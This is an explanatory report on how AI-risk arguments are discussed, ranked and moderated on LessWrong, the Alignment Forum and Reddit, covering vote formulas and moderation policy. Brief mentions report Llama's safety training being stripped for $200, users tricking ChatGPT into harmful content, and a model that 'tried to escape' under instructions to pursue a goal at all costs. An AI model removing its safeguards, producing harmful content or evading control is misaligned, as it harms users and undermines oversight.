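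*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later LessWrong post, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the underlying problem. The puzzle is how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is one-third if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, one-half if you pick a random point along a radius, and one-quarter if you pick the line's midpoint at random. The word "random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to choose the line. The post argues that the same is true of claims that most possible AI goals would be fatal to us.

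One commenter replied that almost any reasonable way of sampling goals would make friendly ones rare, unless someone deliberately built friendliness into it. The author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it deserves less weight the further it is from how developers actually train AI.

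In this exchange, the random-plan argument seems to give a reason to worry about an unspecified search process, but any further conclusion has to come from knowledge of training.

### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

A study of 884 LessWrong posts also uses the random-plan passage as a vivid example of abstract risk, and notes that the passage's author takes phrases like "weighted by length" for granted. The study is the best available evidence on whether discussion of risk at LessWrong became less theoretical once the public could use advanced AI.

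The researchers collected posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after it. They read 20 posts and comments to find recurring themes, then examined six posts closely. The two main framings were abstract risk, meaning catastrophe caused by a future AI's own goals, and tangible risk, meaning harm from the misuse of present systems. People almost always argued for abstract risk philosophically, while they argued for tangible risk from demonstrated abilities. The researchers' main example of tangible risk was that Llama's safety training had been removed for $200.

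To classify the whole collection, the researchers wrote 32 sample sentences for each framing. A program measured how similar each post was to the two sets of sentences and assigned it to the closer one. To test the program, three people classified 40 of the posts by hand, then discussed them and agreed on a final answer for each. The program matched 85% of those answers, while any two of the people had agreed about 80% of the time before the discussion. Because the test covered only 40 posts, the program's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

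Tangible posts rose from 28.5% of posts before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it. The researchers consider this an overestimate, because many posts mix the two framings and the program had to choose one. They also scored how far each post leaned toward tangible risk, leaving out the posts with the least certain classifications. By that measure, the average post moved toward tangible risk by 0.41 standard deviations after ChatGPT and by 0.29 after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The GPT-4 result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the posts with the clearest classifications. It also isn't independent of the ChatGPT result, because most posts written after ChatGPT also came after GPT-4.

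Another problem with the program is that one of its sample sentences for tangible risk is about people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. Nobody could have mentioned ChatGPT before it existed, so some later posts may have scored as more tangible simply because they contained the word. This could account for part of the increase, but probably not all of it, because it is only one sample sentence.

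The study also classified posts by risk rather than by type of argument, so a post about terrorists using AI may be pure speculation, and one about an AI's own goals may report an experiment. Still, in the close reading, framing and style of argument usually went together, so the results suggest a modest move toward experimental evidence. About 60% of the posts were still abstract after ChatGPT. Most authors wrote both kinds of post, so LessWrong probably had not simply split into two camps.

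### What people offer as support in public threads

No one has classified posts from the large AI subreddits in the same way. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* comes closest, and found that personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trusting or distrusting AI. The threads below give examples of this, but they are too few to show how common it is, and most come from general forums rather than AI communities.

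*Godfather of AI tells ‘60 Minutes’ he fears the technology* is a thread on Lemmy, a network of sites similar to Reddit. It begins with a news report in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warns that AI could one day escape our control. One of the most popular replies calls the report propaganda and describes current AI as an unreliable "gimmick". Another predicts that AI will make us stupid long before it can conquer us. Neither addresses Hinton's reasons for worrying, but the headline doesn't include them either, so readers who hadn't watched the interview had little to respond to beyond his reputation and his conclusion.

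In *Is the AGI risk getting a bit overstated?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a user defends ChatGPT partly from personal experience. The user also says that GPT-5 Pro makes things up on only about 1.6% of difficult medical questions, citing only a vague memory of having said so in another thread. Even if the figure is correct, it concerns a product's reliability, not the risk from AGI.

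People in these threads do cite research. Another post in *Is the AGI risk getting a bit overstated?* quotes a review of 14 articles on how relying too much on AI affects people's thinking, which has little to do with whether an AGI would be dangerous. In a different public thread, a commenter who thought AI progress was stalling linked to news coverage of a study by Apple and a report from MIT. The citations looked solid, but the conclusion was wrong, because the length of task that AI systems could complete had grown about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, according to METR (2026), an organization that measures AI abilities.

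METR's chart of that growth is an example of technical evidence that spreads more easily than its explanation. One of its main creators complains that people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Many think the chart shows how long an AI can work by itself, but it measures tasks by the human labor they would require. The problem also occurs on LessWrong, where one user who called the chart probably the most important measure of AI abilities had only recently learned how wide its margins of error were.

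Screenshots have a similar weakness. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is good evidence that the chatbot can produce that answer, but it may leave out earlier messages and shows little about how the chatbot usually responds. Academics sometimes rely on the same kind of evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and he quotes its refusal as a sign that language models understand morality. The refusal suggests that the model can identify the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act.

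Some threads are purely practical. *Mining Reddit* (2025) summarizes a Reddit thread about using AI in which people advised each other to check facts, challenge the AI's answers and set aside time without technology. Nobody needs a theorem for that. (The summary itself came from ChatGPT, so it may have missed some of the less tidy contributions.)

Lay commenters also make conceptual arguments, often in compressed form. On a programmers' forum, one person suggested that a superintelligence might object to the existence of humans for reasons only it could understand. Bensinger reaches a similar conclusion but explains why very different goals would lead to the same result, so a critic can say exactly where the reasoning fails. The commenter's argument is hard to dispute because it relies on reasons no human could understand.

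### Shared assumptions and missing critics

Surviving years of discussion on LessWrong is weaker evidence for an argument if the people who would have attacked it were never there. A forecaster from Samotsvety, a group known for its predictions, made this objection in an essay about high estimates of AI risk. The forecaster argued that a small, intelligent community has spent a long time developing arguments that AI will be catastrophic, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against, because people who find the idea absurd mostly work on other things.

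The essay quotes one of the forecaster's colleagues, who compares this to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so a fair-minded person who reads everything may find that the defenders have an answer for each objection. The colleague admits that the same imbalance can favor a correct view, as it did when defenders of evolution compiled their replies to creationists. The imbalance therefore doesn't show that the arguments are wrong, but it does make "we have answered every objection" weaker evidence than it seems.

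The forecaster also distrusts long chains of reasoning built from vague concepts. If an argument has six steps and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion is only about 26% likely. Bensinger answers that disaster doesn't depend on any single chain, since there are many ways for things to go badly and few for them to go well. Which description is right depends on the details, and the forecaster would give some weight to both. The forecaster's essay still treats the danger as serious, putting the chance of doom at around 10%.

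There is some direct evidence that researchers with other views have stayed away. In an older thread about what discourages participation, a safety researcher described a set of assumptions common on the two forums, including a focus on extremely intelligent systems, utility functions (numerical descriptions of what an agent wants) and exact precision. The researcher thought all of the Alignment Forum's last 20 or so posts, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, came from that viewpoint. The researcher mostly disagreed with the emphasis on precision and utility functions, but said the main discouragement was the lack of like-minded people. Another participant urged the researcher to keep posting so that other views would at least be visible. One person classified this small number of posts, and the forum may have changed a good deal since.

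Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, complained more harshly on Twitter that LessWrong's community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. He said that at least four out of five trained researchers who tried to engage with it would have an experience like his. His main example was Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CIRL), which he and his co-authors introduced in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a robot both do well when the person's goals are met, but only the person knows those goals, so the robot has to learn them from the person's behavior.

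Hadfield-Menell says he meant CIRL as a precise language for analyzing a class of alignment problems. In his experience, people from LessWrong treated it as a proposed solution and then explained why it wouldn't work. He found them incurious about its purpose and objected that a theory can be useful even if its assumptions are unrealistic.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the site had given CIRL enormous attention, with more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He also blamed the misunderstanding on Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, who in his view had publicly promoted CIRL as a solution. Habryka thought it reasonable for people to criticize the version they kept hearing about. He added that he could find no LessWrong comment in which Hadfield-Menell had tried to correct the record.

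Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Hadfield-Menell's research group, agreed with parts of both accounts. He confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had explained his interpretation to several people in person, and guessed that the typical LessWrong commenter hadn't read the paper. But he said that academic reviewers made the same mistake at an "embarrassingly" high rate, and that some members of the research group made it too. Chan thought someone like him could have improved the discussion by spending about 25 hours using CIRL to analyze a proposal that LessWrong users already cared about.

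Habryka's figures are evidence against the charge that LessWrong ignored CIRL, but not against the charge that it discussed the wrong version, since a hundred posts can repeat one misreading. Hadfield-Menell's estimate of four in five is a guess, and because he never posted on the site, his experience is poor evidence of how its users would have treated him. His absence does fit the selection objection, however, because he had a correction to make to a much-discussed idea and decided that LessWrong wasn't worth the trouble.

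Some critics have stayed on LessWrong. Nora Belrose and Pope posted *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* there, and *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, also posted there, calls the support for one popular scenario "flimsy". Pope objected to Bensinger on Twitter, and Bensinger copied the objections under his own post. These examples show that dissent can reach LessWrong's readers, but not how much never reaches them.

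Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, note that scholars such as Timnit Gebru have criticized the idea of existential risk particularly in the popular media. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the AI safety community. A commenter on their essay objected that it is unfair to accept only empirical evidence. Both complaints have some merit, because a critic needs a definite target and a conceptual argument can be sound before anyone has run an experiment.

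The best check on the forums' insularity is to have outsiders examine their arguments. Thorstad and Tarsney did this for instrumental convergence, and neither dismissed it as nonsense. Tarsney defended a limited version, while Thorstad found that the leading arguments don't establish the catastrophic version. If their assessments are typical, LessWrong's users have identified a real reason for concern but are too confident about how much follows from it.

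## How votes decide what is read

Few readers reach the end of a long comment thread, so the order of posts and comments largely determines which arguments they see. Reddit and LessWrong both use votes to set that order, but Reddit's published formulas give every user's vote the same weight, while an experienced LessWrong user can outvote several newcomers. LessWrong also lets people vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it.

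### How Reddit ranks posts

Reddit published most of its code until 2017, including the formula for its "hot" ranking. For a post with U upvotes and D downvotes, a later version of the formula was:

hot = sign(U − D) × log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + t / 45,000

U − D is the post's score, and its sign is 1 if the score is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. The "max" prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. The variable t is the number of seconds between a fixed date in December 2005 and the post's submission.

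Because of the logarithm, a score of 10 adds one point, a score of 100 adds two and a score of 1,000 adds three. The first ten net upvotes therefore help a post as much as the next ninety. Newer posts start with more points because the time term depends on when a post is submitted. That term never changes afterward, so a post doesn't lose points as it ages.

Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post starts with one point more than a post from 12.5 hours earlier. According to *Sorting*, a developers' guide to Reddit's code, the older post therefore needs ten times the score to rank equally. For example, an essay posted at 8 a.m. with a score of 200 ranks equally with a meme posted at 8:30 p.m. with a score of 20. Doubling the essay's score would make up for less than four hours of that gap.

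*Deriving the Reddit Formula* rewrites the positive case with natural logarithms, as ln(U − D) + t/19,543, which makes it easier to see that the ranking is equivalent to shrinking each post's score exponentially with age. A post that is a week older than its rival would need about 27 trillion times the score to match it, so even a brilliant post will drop from the top of the ranking within days.

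People can upvote a joke in seconds but need longer to read an essay, and this delay has little effect on the essay's rank under the formula. An essay needs a score only about 13% higher to rank level with a joke posted 40 minutes later. The bigger disadvantage for long essays is probably that fewer people finish them and vote.

### How Reddit ranks comments

Reddit ranks comments by a different method, called "best". Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes an explanation by Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind xkcd. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes has a perfect record but very little evidence behind it. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may deserve to rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, because the first would probably have fewer than 20 downvotes by the time it had 40 upvotes.

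The method estimates the range in which a comment's true share of upvotes probably lies and ranks it by the bottom of that range:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of votes, p is the share that are upvotes, and z sets how cautious the estimate is. With z = 1.96, for a 95% range, Munroe's three comments get 0.21, 0.62 and 0.54. The comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote comes first, even though its net score of 9 is less than half of the third comment's 20.

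Reddit hoped this would stop the earliest comments from staying at the top just because more people had seen them. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that it failed "miserably". The formula can correct for how few people have voted on a late comment, but it doesn't get more people to scroll down and read it.

LessWrong once borrowed the same method. *New “Best” comment sorting system*, an announcement on the old version of the site, predicted that it would make good late comments much more visible. Years later, a reader complained in the comments under the *LessWrong FAQ* that there is little reason to comment after the first wave of readers has left. The reader suggested ranking comments by upvotes per view, which would require the site to record how many people had visited since each comment appeared.

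### What Reddit does now

The old formulas no longer fully explain what Reddit's users see. In a 2026 job notice, *Senior Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Ranking Platform*, Reddit says that a machine-learning system powers more than 40 of its products, including the home feed, search and the feeds of individual subreddits. According to an earlier announcement quoted by Social Media Today, the home feed on Reddit's mobile app uses each person's votes, subscriptions, posts and comments to predict what they will like. Two subscribers to r/singularity may therefore see different posts from it, and neither can look up the reason.

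Outsiders can still learn something by watching a feed. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues studied r/popular, a feed that showed everyone the same ranking of posts from across Reddit. They recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for the 11 months ending in February 2023 and analyzed a random sample of 10,000 posts from 694 subreddits.

Recent comments helped posts rise. The researchers compared posts that had been in similar positions and estimated that getting more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11% and cut its odds of moving down by about 12%. Moving up then increased the rate of new comments by about 8%. The effects are modest, but they reinforce each other, and a post may go through the cycle many times.

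The count included every comment, whether it praised or attacked the post. A misleading claim about AI could therefore stay visible partly because many people were correcting it. Chan and colleagues found little evidence that toxic comments or comments removed by moderators gave a post any special advantage, except possibly in the top ten.

Reddit has since moved away from this shared feed. heise online's *More personalization* reports that Reddit is pushing r/popular into the background for new accounts, and quotes chief executive Steve Huffman as saying that the feed "sucks". According to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025), Huffman complained that it mostly showed what Reddit's most active users liked. Any ranking by votes has this problem, because the people who vote most have the most influence even when every vote counts equally.

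### How LessWrong weights votes

A LessWrong user's karma is the total karma of everything they have written, and it determines how much their own votes count. Users click once for an ordinary vote and hold the button down, or tap twice on a phone, for a strong vote. The table shows part of the scale from LessWrong's *Vote Strength*.

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
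| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weight of a strong vote grows much more slowly than karma. A user with 10,000 karma has a thousand times as much as a user with 10, but their strong vote counts only four and a half times as much. Choosing between ordinary and strong votes can affect a user's influence more than another few years of writing. For a user with 10,000 karma, a strong vote counts for 9 points and an ordinary vote for 2, so someone who always casts strong votes has far more influence than someone with the same karma who rarely does.

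LessWrong relies mostly on etiquette to prevent this. In the discussion under *Vote Strength*, one user admits to using strong upvotes more often and calls it a bad habit. The site does prohibit mass voting and voting with extra accounts, and staff can reverse a person's past votes.

### From karma to the front page

LessWrong's traditional list of posts uses the ranking formula from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. *How ranking works* (2013) gives it as:

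rank score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

LessWrong's ranking formula uses karma instead of the number of votes, so experienced users' heavier votes have more effect on the ranking. With Hacker News's constants, which may differ somewhat from LessWrong's, the formula requires a 14.5-hour-old post to have about 24 times the votes of a two-hour-old post to rank equally, compared with ten times under Reddit's hot formula. After the first day, Reddit's formula penalizes age more, and a week-old post needs more than 300 billion times the votes of a day-old one, compared with about 68 times under the Hacker News formula. A long post about alignment therefore has a better chance of staying visible on LessWrong while people work through it.

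The staff also adjust the ranking by subject. By default, posts about rationality and about understanding the world get a boost, even though the site is one of the main places where people publish alignment research. The staff introduced the boost when AI posts seemed likely to "eat everything". Users can change these settings for themselves.

LessWrong's staff thought even this formula favored recent posts too much. *Take the wheel, Shoggoth* praises it for being simple and predictable, but points out that the best posts for a new user are unlikely to be from the last week or two. The staff later made a mixed list the default for logged-in users. Half of it comes from the karma formula and half from a commercial recommendation engine that uses each person's reading history (*Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*).

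LessWrong's front page has therefore become more like Reddit's, though LessWrong's staff publish far more about how their page works, and users can switch back to the old list. Some users remain uneasy. One commented on *LessWrong Feed*, a post announcing a trial of a scrolling feed, that an algorithmic feed feels like constant manipulation, even though the staff had promised to explain how the feed chose most items and to let people adjust it.

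### Agreement votes and the Alignment Forum's karma

A single vote can mean that a comment is useful, that it is correct or that the voter likes its author. LessWrong's staff tried to separate some of these meanings in *Open Thread Jan 2022 Vote Experiment* (2022), where people could also rate comments for truth, aim, clarity and "seeking". One user almost hated the experiment because voting and reading both took longer.

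Each comment on LessWrong has an ordinary karma vote and a separate agreement vote. The agreement total appears beside the karma but doesn't affect the comment's rank or its author's karma. Someone can upvote a comment for making a strong case and also mark it as wrong. Posts have no agreement vote.

The Alignment Forum has its own karma, which counts only the votes of people with voting rights there. Their votes on a shared post or comment also count toward its LessWrong karma, but a typical LessWrong user's vote doesn't affect its Alignment Forum karma. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, Alignment Forum readers see only the Alignment Forum score, while LessWrong readers see both. LessWrong readers can therefore notice when a post is much more popular with the site's general readership than with the researchers.

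### The same comment on both sites

Suppose someone writes a careful comment defending an unpopular view. Thirty newcomers downvote it, and four veterans upvote it as strongly as they can. On LessWrong, assume the veterans have 10,000 karma each and the newcomers cast ordinary votes. Both totals exclude any automatic vote from the author.

| | Reddit | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty newcomers' downvotes | −30 | −30 |
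| Four veterans' upvotes | +4 | +36 |
| Total | −26 | +6 |

Reddit's "best" method gives the comment a lower bound of about 0.05, well below the 0.21 of a comment with a single upvote, so it would appear near the bottom of the thread, where few people would see it. The hot formula would rank a post with the same votes as though it had a neutral score and had been submitted almost 18 hours earlier. On LessWrong, the comment has a respectable score and stays readable.

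The result depends on how much karma the voters have and whether they use strong votes. If the veterans had only 1,000 karma each, their votes would add 24 points and the total would be −6. If the thirty newcomers had 100 karma each and used strong downvotes, they would subtract 90 points, and even four users at the top of the scale could add back only 64. The weights help a few experienced users resist a crowd that votes casually, but a crowd that uses strong votes can still outvote them.

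Agreement votes could change the outcome more than vote weights do. If the thirty newcomers objected only to the comment's conclusion and used the agreement vote as intended, the comment would have 36 karma and an agreement score of −30. It would rank highly, and readers could clearly see that many others thought it was wrong. But newcomers are the least likely to know that LessWrong expects them to vote on agreement separately from karma.

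If the same comment appeared on the Alignment Forum and the four veterans were members there, its score on that site would reflect only their approval. Readers would have to look at LessWrong to see that the newcomers objected.

### Whether votes track quality

All of these systems are based on the assumption that votes contain some information about quality. The best-known experimental test of this is *Social Influence Bias* (2013), in which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a social news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one fake upvote, one fake downvote, or no fake vote. Because the assignment was random, the three groups should have been equally good on average.

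The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A planted downvote had no comparable lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. The researchers found herding after planted upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but didn't detect it in economics or information technology. A debate about AI risk could resemble any of these, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be on r/singularity or LessWrong.

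LessWrong's vote weights might make herding worse, because the first vote on a comment may be worth nine points, while the planted vote in the experiment was worth one. But the person who casts that first vote has probably read a lot of comments and may judge them better than chance, whereas the experiment planted its votes at random. The experiment shows that early votes influence later ones, but it didn't measure how much an informed early vote would help or hurt.

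Many Reddit users also vote on things they haven't read. In *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Maria Glenski, Corey Pennycuff and Tim Weninger recorded the activity of 309 Reddit users for a year. The participants rated 73% of the posts they voted on without first opening the content, so in those cases they were mostly judging a headline or a preview. They were volunteers, so the exact figure may not apply to everyone, but only a large error would change the general picture.

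Users can often judge a joke or a picture from the feed, but voting from the feed is a serious problem for news about AI research. The headline may say that a model "tried to escape", while only the article explains that researchers had instructed it to pursue a goal at all costs. A high score for that post would mean that the headline appealed to people.

LessWrong's staff found a similar weakness on their own site. When they first tested their recommendation engine, people clicked on its suggestions 20–30% more often than on the usual list. They then found that it was recommending the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. They had hoped votes would help identify better posts, but users rarely voted, and they seemed to vote for the clickbait at least as much. The staff eventually required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old, which reduced clicks but made the list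 more varied.

That is one staff member's account of the data, not a controlled test of quality. It is still notable because the staff had good reason to hope that users' votes would solve the problem.

Votes can still separate very good things from very bad ones. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts assigned more than 14,000 people to separate online music markets that offered the same 48 songs. As Chan and colleagues recount, ranking the songs by downloads made success more unequal and less predictable. A song could be a hit in one market and a failure in another. But the songs that people liked most when they couldn't see others' choices rarely did very badly, and the least liked rarely did very well. If the same is true of forum posts, a post with 200 karma is probably better than one with −10, but the difference between 200 and 80 may be mostly luck.

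Every year, LessWrong users vote on which posts from the previous year have proved most valuable. This creates an unusual opportunity to test how well a post's original karma predicts the later vote, but there doesn't seem to be a careful published study. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because many of the same people vote both times, they can see the original karma, and a post that nobody noticed at first is unlikely to be reconsidered. It would be better to ask knowledgeable outsiders to rate a random sample of posts with the karma hidden.

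The closest discussion is on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as possible, which runs on LessWrong's software. In *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma*, one commenter expects a post's impact to be weakly related to its karma (its score from votes), because people vote for topics that are familiar and easy to follow. A specialized post might get a modest score from a small audience that read it carefully and still have much more effect than a popular one.

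*Forum karma overrates some posts* raises the same concern. One suggestion there is to adjust votes by topic, so that a strong vote worth 6 points would count as 4 on posts about the community, which everyone has an opinion on, and 9 on posts about neglected subjects. These are opinions, not measurements, but they identify a problem with using karma to compare a technical alignment post with a general essay. Karma depends on how many people felt able to judge a post as well as on how good they thought it was.

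### For and against weighted votes

Weighted votes protect a community's standards when many people arrive at once. In the discussion under *Vote Strength*, one user recalls that this was part of the reason for introducing them. On r/singularity, where most members arrived after ChatGPT's release, votes count equally, so new members could change what ranked highly without persuading any older ones. The newcomers may have had better taste, but a community that exists to maintain an unusual standard of argument can't let its newest members redefine that standard.

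Weighting votes also makes cheating harder. If all votes counted equally, thirty fake accounts could bury a comment, but on LessWrong four experienced users could undo the damage. A fake account would have to write things people liked before its votes counted for more, and gaining even one extra point per vote would take a lot of work.

The same arithmetic can protect a mistake. If thirty newcomers upvote a careful criticism of one of LessWrong's favorite ideas and four veterans with 10,000 karma strongly downvote it, the total is −6, whether the veterans are defending good reasoning or their own opinions. One commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a proposal on the EA Forum, was astonished that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Nobody on the EA Forum then had enough karma for a strong vote worth more than 9, so the actual gap was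 at most 9 to 1, which is still large.

Karma is also a poor substitute for expertise, because people earn it by writing often, on one site, about things its readers like. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who thought LessWrong had misunderstood his work on CIRL, would have started with a vote worth one point in a discussion of his own paper. A software engineer with 1,000 karma from posts about productivity could have outvoted him six to one. An EA Forum user similarly complained of having about three and a half times the voting weight of an established academic who was too busy to build up a record on the site.

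The advantage can also compound. A newcomer can reach 100 karma with twelve strong upvotes from users who have 10,000 karma each, but would need a hundred ordinary upvotes from other newcomers. People the veterans like therefore gain voting power much faster, and can use it to reward similar writing. Disagreements among veterans limit this effect, as does the slow growth of voting power with karma. But these limits do little when nearly all veterans share a belief, which is when a community most needs outside criticism.

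Giving experienced users heavier votes seems easier to justify as a way to protect standards of argument than as a way to protect conclusions. Experienced users are probably better than newcomers at recognizing whether a comment explains its reasoning or repeats an old misunderstanding. They have no such clear advantage in judging whether advanced AI will be catastrophic, and well-informed people outside the site disagree with them about it. If experienced users used their heavier votes only to reward good reasoning, most of the objection to weighted voting would disappear.

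Agreement votes let veterans who dislike a conclusion say so without downvoting the comment. A dissenting comment can then earn karma even when its agreement score shows that most readers reject it, and its author can gain voting power by arguing well for an unpopular position. This is an improvement on a single vote, where a low score could mean "badly argued" or merely "wrong".

But the separation relies on people judging an argument separately from whether they like its conclusion. When LessWrong introduced the feature, some users doubted that people could do this. One predicted that karma and agreement would usually move together, and another found "I agree" hard to distinguish from "this is the sort of thing I want to see here". Others found the distinction easy and welcomed it. Another user objected that agreement should affect ranking, because a correct answer is often more useful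 than an interesting wrong one.

The feature also leaves much of the original problem unsolved. Users can cast strong agreement votes, so the total isn't a simple head count. More importantly, the front page ranks posts, but the separate vote is available only on comments, so a reader who disagrees with a post can only comment or withhold karma. A veteran who downvotes a critical post because its conclusion seems wrong can still push it out of sight, and then few people will reach its comments. Agreement votes probably make LessWrong's discussions fairer mainly for dissenters who already have an audience.

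## Moderation and admission

Votes only affect posts that moderators let people see. On most subreddits, a newcomer's post appears first, and moderators remove it later if it breaks a rule. On LessWrong, a staff member reads a newcomer's first post before it appears. The Alignment Forum accepts very little from people who aren't already established researchers.

Suppose someone who has never read a paper on alignment writes a 2,000-word plan for making advanced AI safe, polishes it with ChatGPT, and wants feedback. What happens to the plan depends heavily on where they post it.

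### Posting on a subreddit

On a large subreddit such as r/singularity, the plan would probably appear within seconds, but it might then be removed. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes Reddit's moderation as a mix of volunteers, user reports, and Automod, a program that looks for words or patterns moderators have chosen. Horne adds that people who left the subreddit years ago may have written some of the Automod rules.

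Some subreddits also block accounts that are too new or have too little karma, mainly to stop spam. In a statement quoted in Stuff (2026), Reddit calls these thresholds "invisible barriers" and mentions "unclear removals". Someone who creates an account just to post the plan might therefore have the post removed without learning why. Moderators can reduce this confusion with a tool that checks a draft against their rules and tells the user what to fix before posting.

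Reddit is trying to automate more of the judgment in moderation. In August 2026 it expanded Rules Hub, which uses an LLM to assess whether a post breaks the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Moderators still write the rules and choose whether the system flags a post for review or removes it. They can also test a rule on old posts first and look up why the system acted. This could help a subreddit about AI risk, because Automod can't enforce a rule like "no low-effort speculation" by searching for words.

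Moderation in the large AI subreddits probably hasn't changed much yet. Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities, but at the August launch it offered the system only to newly created subreddits and said Rules Hub wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit promised not to change how any existing community enforces its rules until moderators had helped test the replacements.

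### Subreddits with conditions of their own

r/ControlProblem's reading requirement was modest in about late 2024, when the subreddit had roughly 22,000 subscribers. For anyone new to the subject, one introduction was enough. The moderators may have changed the wording since.

The rule applied especially to people who claimed to have solved the problem or dismissed it as a non-issue, and such posts were explicitly unwelcome. The newcomer's plan would have fallen into the first group. Excluding the second group is more worrying, because the community will then hear fewer objections to its main assumption, that the problem is real. In practice, the moderators seem to have tolerated doubts phrased as questions. In one post from the same period, a user suggested that an AGI might be aligned by default, since even Microsoft's Copilot understands that "don't be an ass" isn't about donkeys, and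 asked what the argument was missing.

r/MachineLearning, with about 3.1 million members, has a description that consists mostly of directions to other places. As The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning* records it, beginners should go to two subreddits for learners, people who want career advice should go to another, and anyone who wants to discuss AGI should go to r/singularity.

This directs general discussion of AGI away from a community with a lot of technical knowledge and toward one that anyone can join to speculate. It isn't necessarily a ban, and a research paper with alignment experiments would presumably still be welcome. But a newcomer who went where they were directed would be less likely to hear from someone who could explain why the plan wouldn't work on a real system.

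### First-post review on LessWrong

LessWrong's staff would read the plan before publishing it. In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a 2023 announcement, they said they would refuse weak posts and list them in a public section of the site, usually with an explanation. They didn't leave the decision to voters because many people would waste time on a weak post before it was downvoted, and it could still turn up in search results. They made the refusals public so that others could check their judgment, since the moderators often disagreed with one another.

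The staff have a set of standard reasons for refusal. They introduced one, "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", because so many new users wanted to write about AI. Others cover muddled reasoning, unclear introductions, "Gratuitously Offensive" content, and neglect of basic habits such as defining terms and putting numbers on uncertainty.

Moderators may also refuse a post because it ignores earlier discussion of its subject. A newcomer can make this mistake by arguing against a position without identifying anyone who holds it. The requirement sensibly discourages people from attacking arguments that nobody made, but it also favors people who already know the site. An outsider with a good objection to instrumental convergence might need several evenings to find the right posts to link to, which a regular user would already know.

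Anyone who disagrees with a refusal can message the staff, raise it in the monthly open thread, or write a post about moderation in general. The staff promised to listen but not necessarily to change their minds. They also argued that review should make newcomers less afraid to post, because private feedback from a moderator is less painful than downvotes from a crowd. They have since made the process sound more demanding, and by 2026 LessWrong's guidance compared a first post to a job application.

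LessWrong's public *Moderation Log* gives a good idea of what the staff turn away. In mid-2025, seven of the ten latest refused posts carried the reason "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work", and an eighth was labeled "Not obviously not Language Model". Several of the ten offered a grand new framework, including a model of time with three dimensions and a "symbolic cognitive system" for working with chatbots. The moderators refused one post even though its author said in a note that ChatGPT had only helped with editing and summarizing and that the core arguments were the author's own.

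A reader who looked through the list when it launched said that it hurt their eyes but increased their respect for the moderators. Some of the rejections also look like mistakes. The comments rejected in 2025 included not only an advertisement for an editing service and a message about AI's "equivalent of a soul" but also an offer of lecture slides from someone who had taught a course on AI safety at Princeton. The offer might have been out of place in its thread, but it is hard to see why the site would want to keep its author out. On a subreddit, an outsider would have been unlikely to notice the rejection.

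One newcomer's complaint, later published on the EA Forum, shows how frustrating the process can be. The newcomer had submitted a proposal for measuring alignment, starting from the preservation of life. By their account, they were first told it was too simple, so they added detail, and then told it was too complex, so they simplified it. A moderator then explained that they had a policy of not reading the post closely enough to decide, and that they didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer tried the open thread instead and got banned.

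The newcomer blamed an echo chamber and a lack of diversity, but a reader on the EA Forum said the ideas seemed scattered and the post was very hard to follow. The newcomer thanked the reader for the honest feedback.

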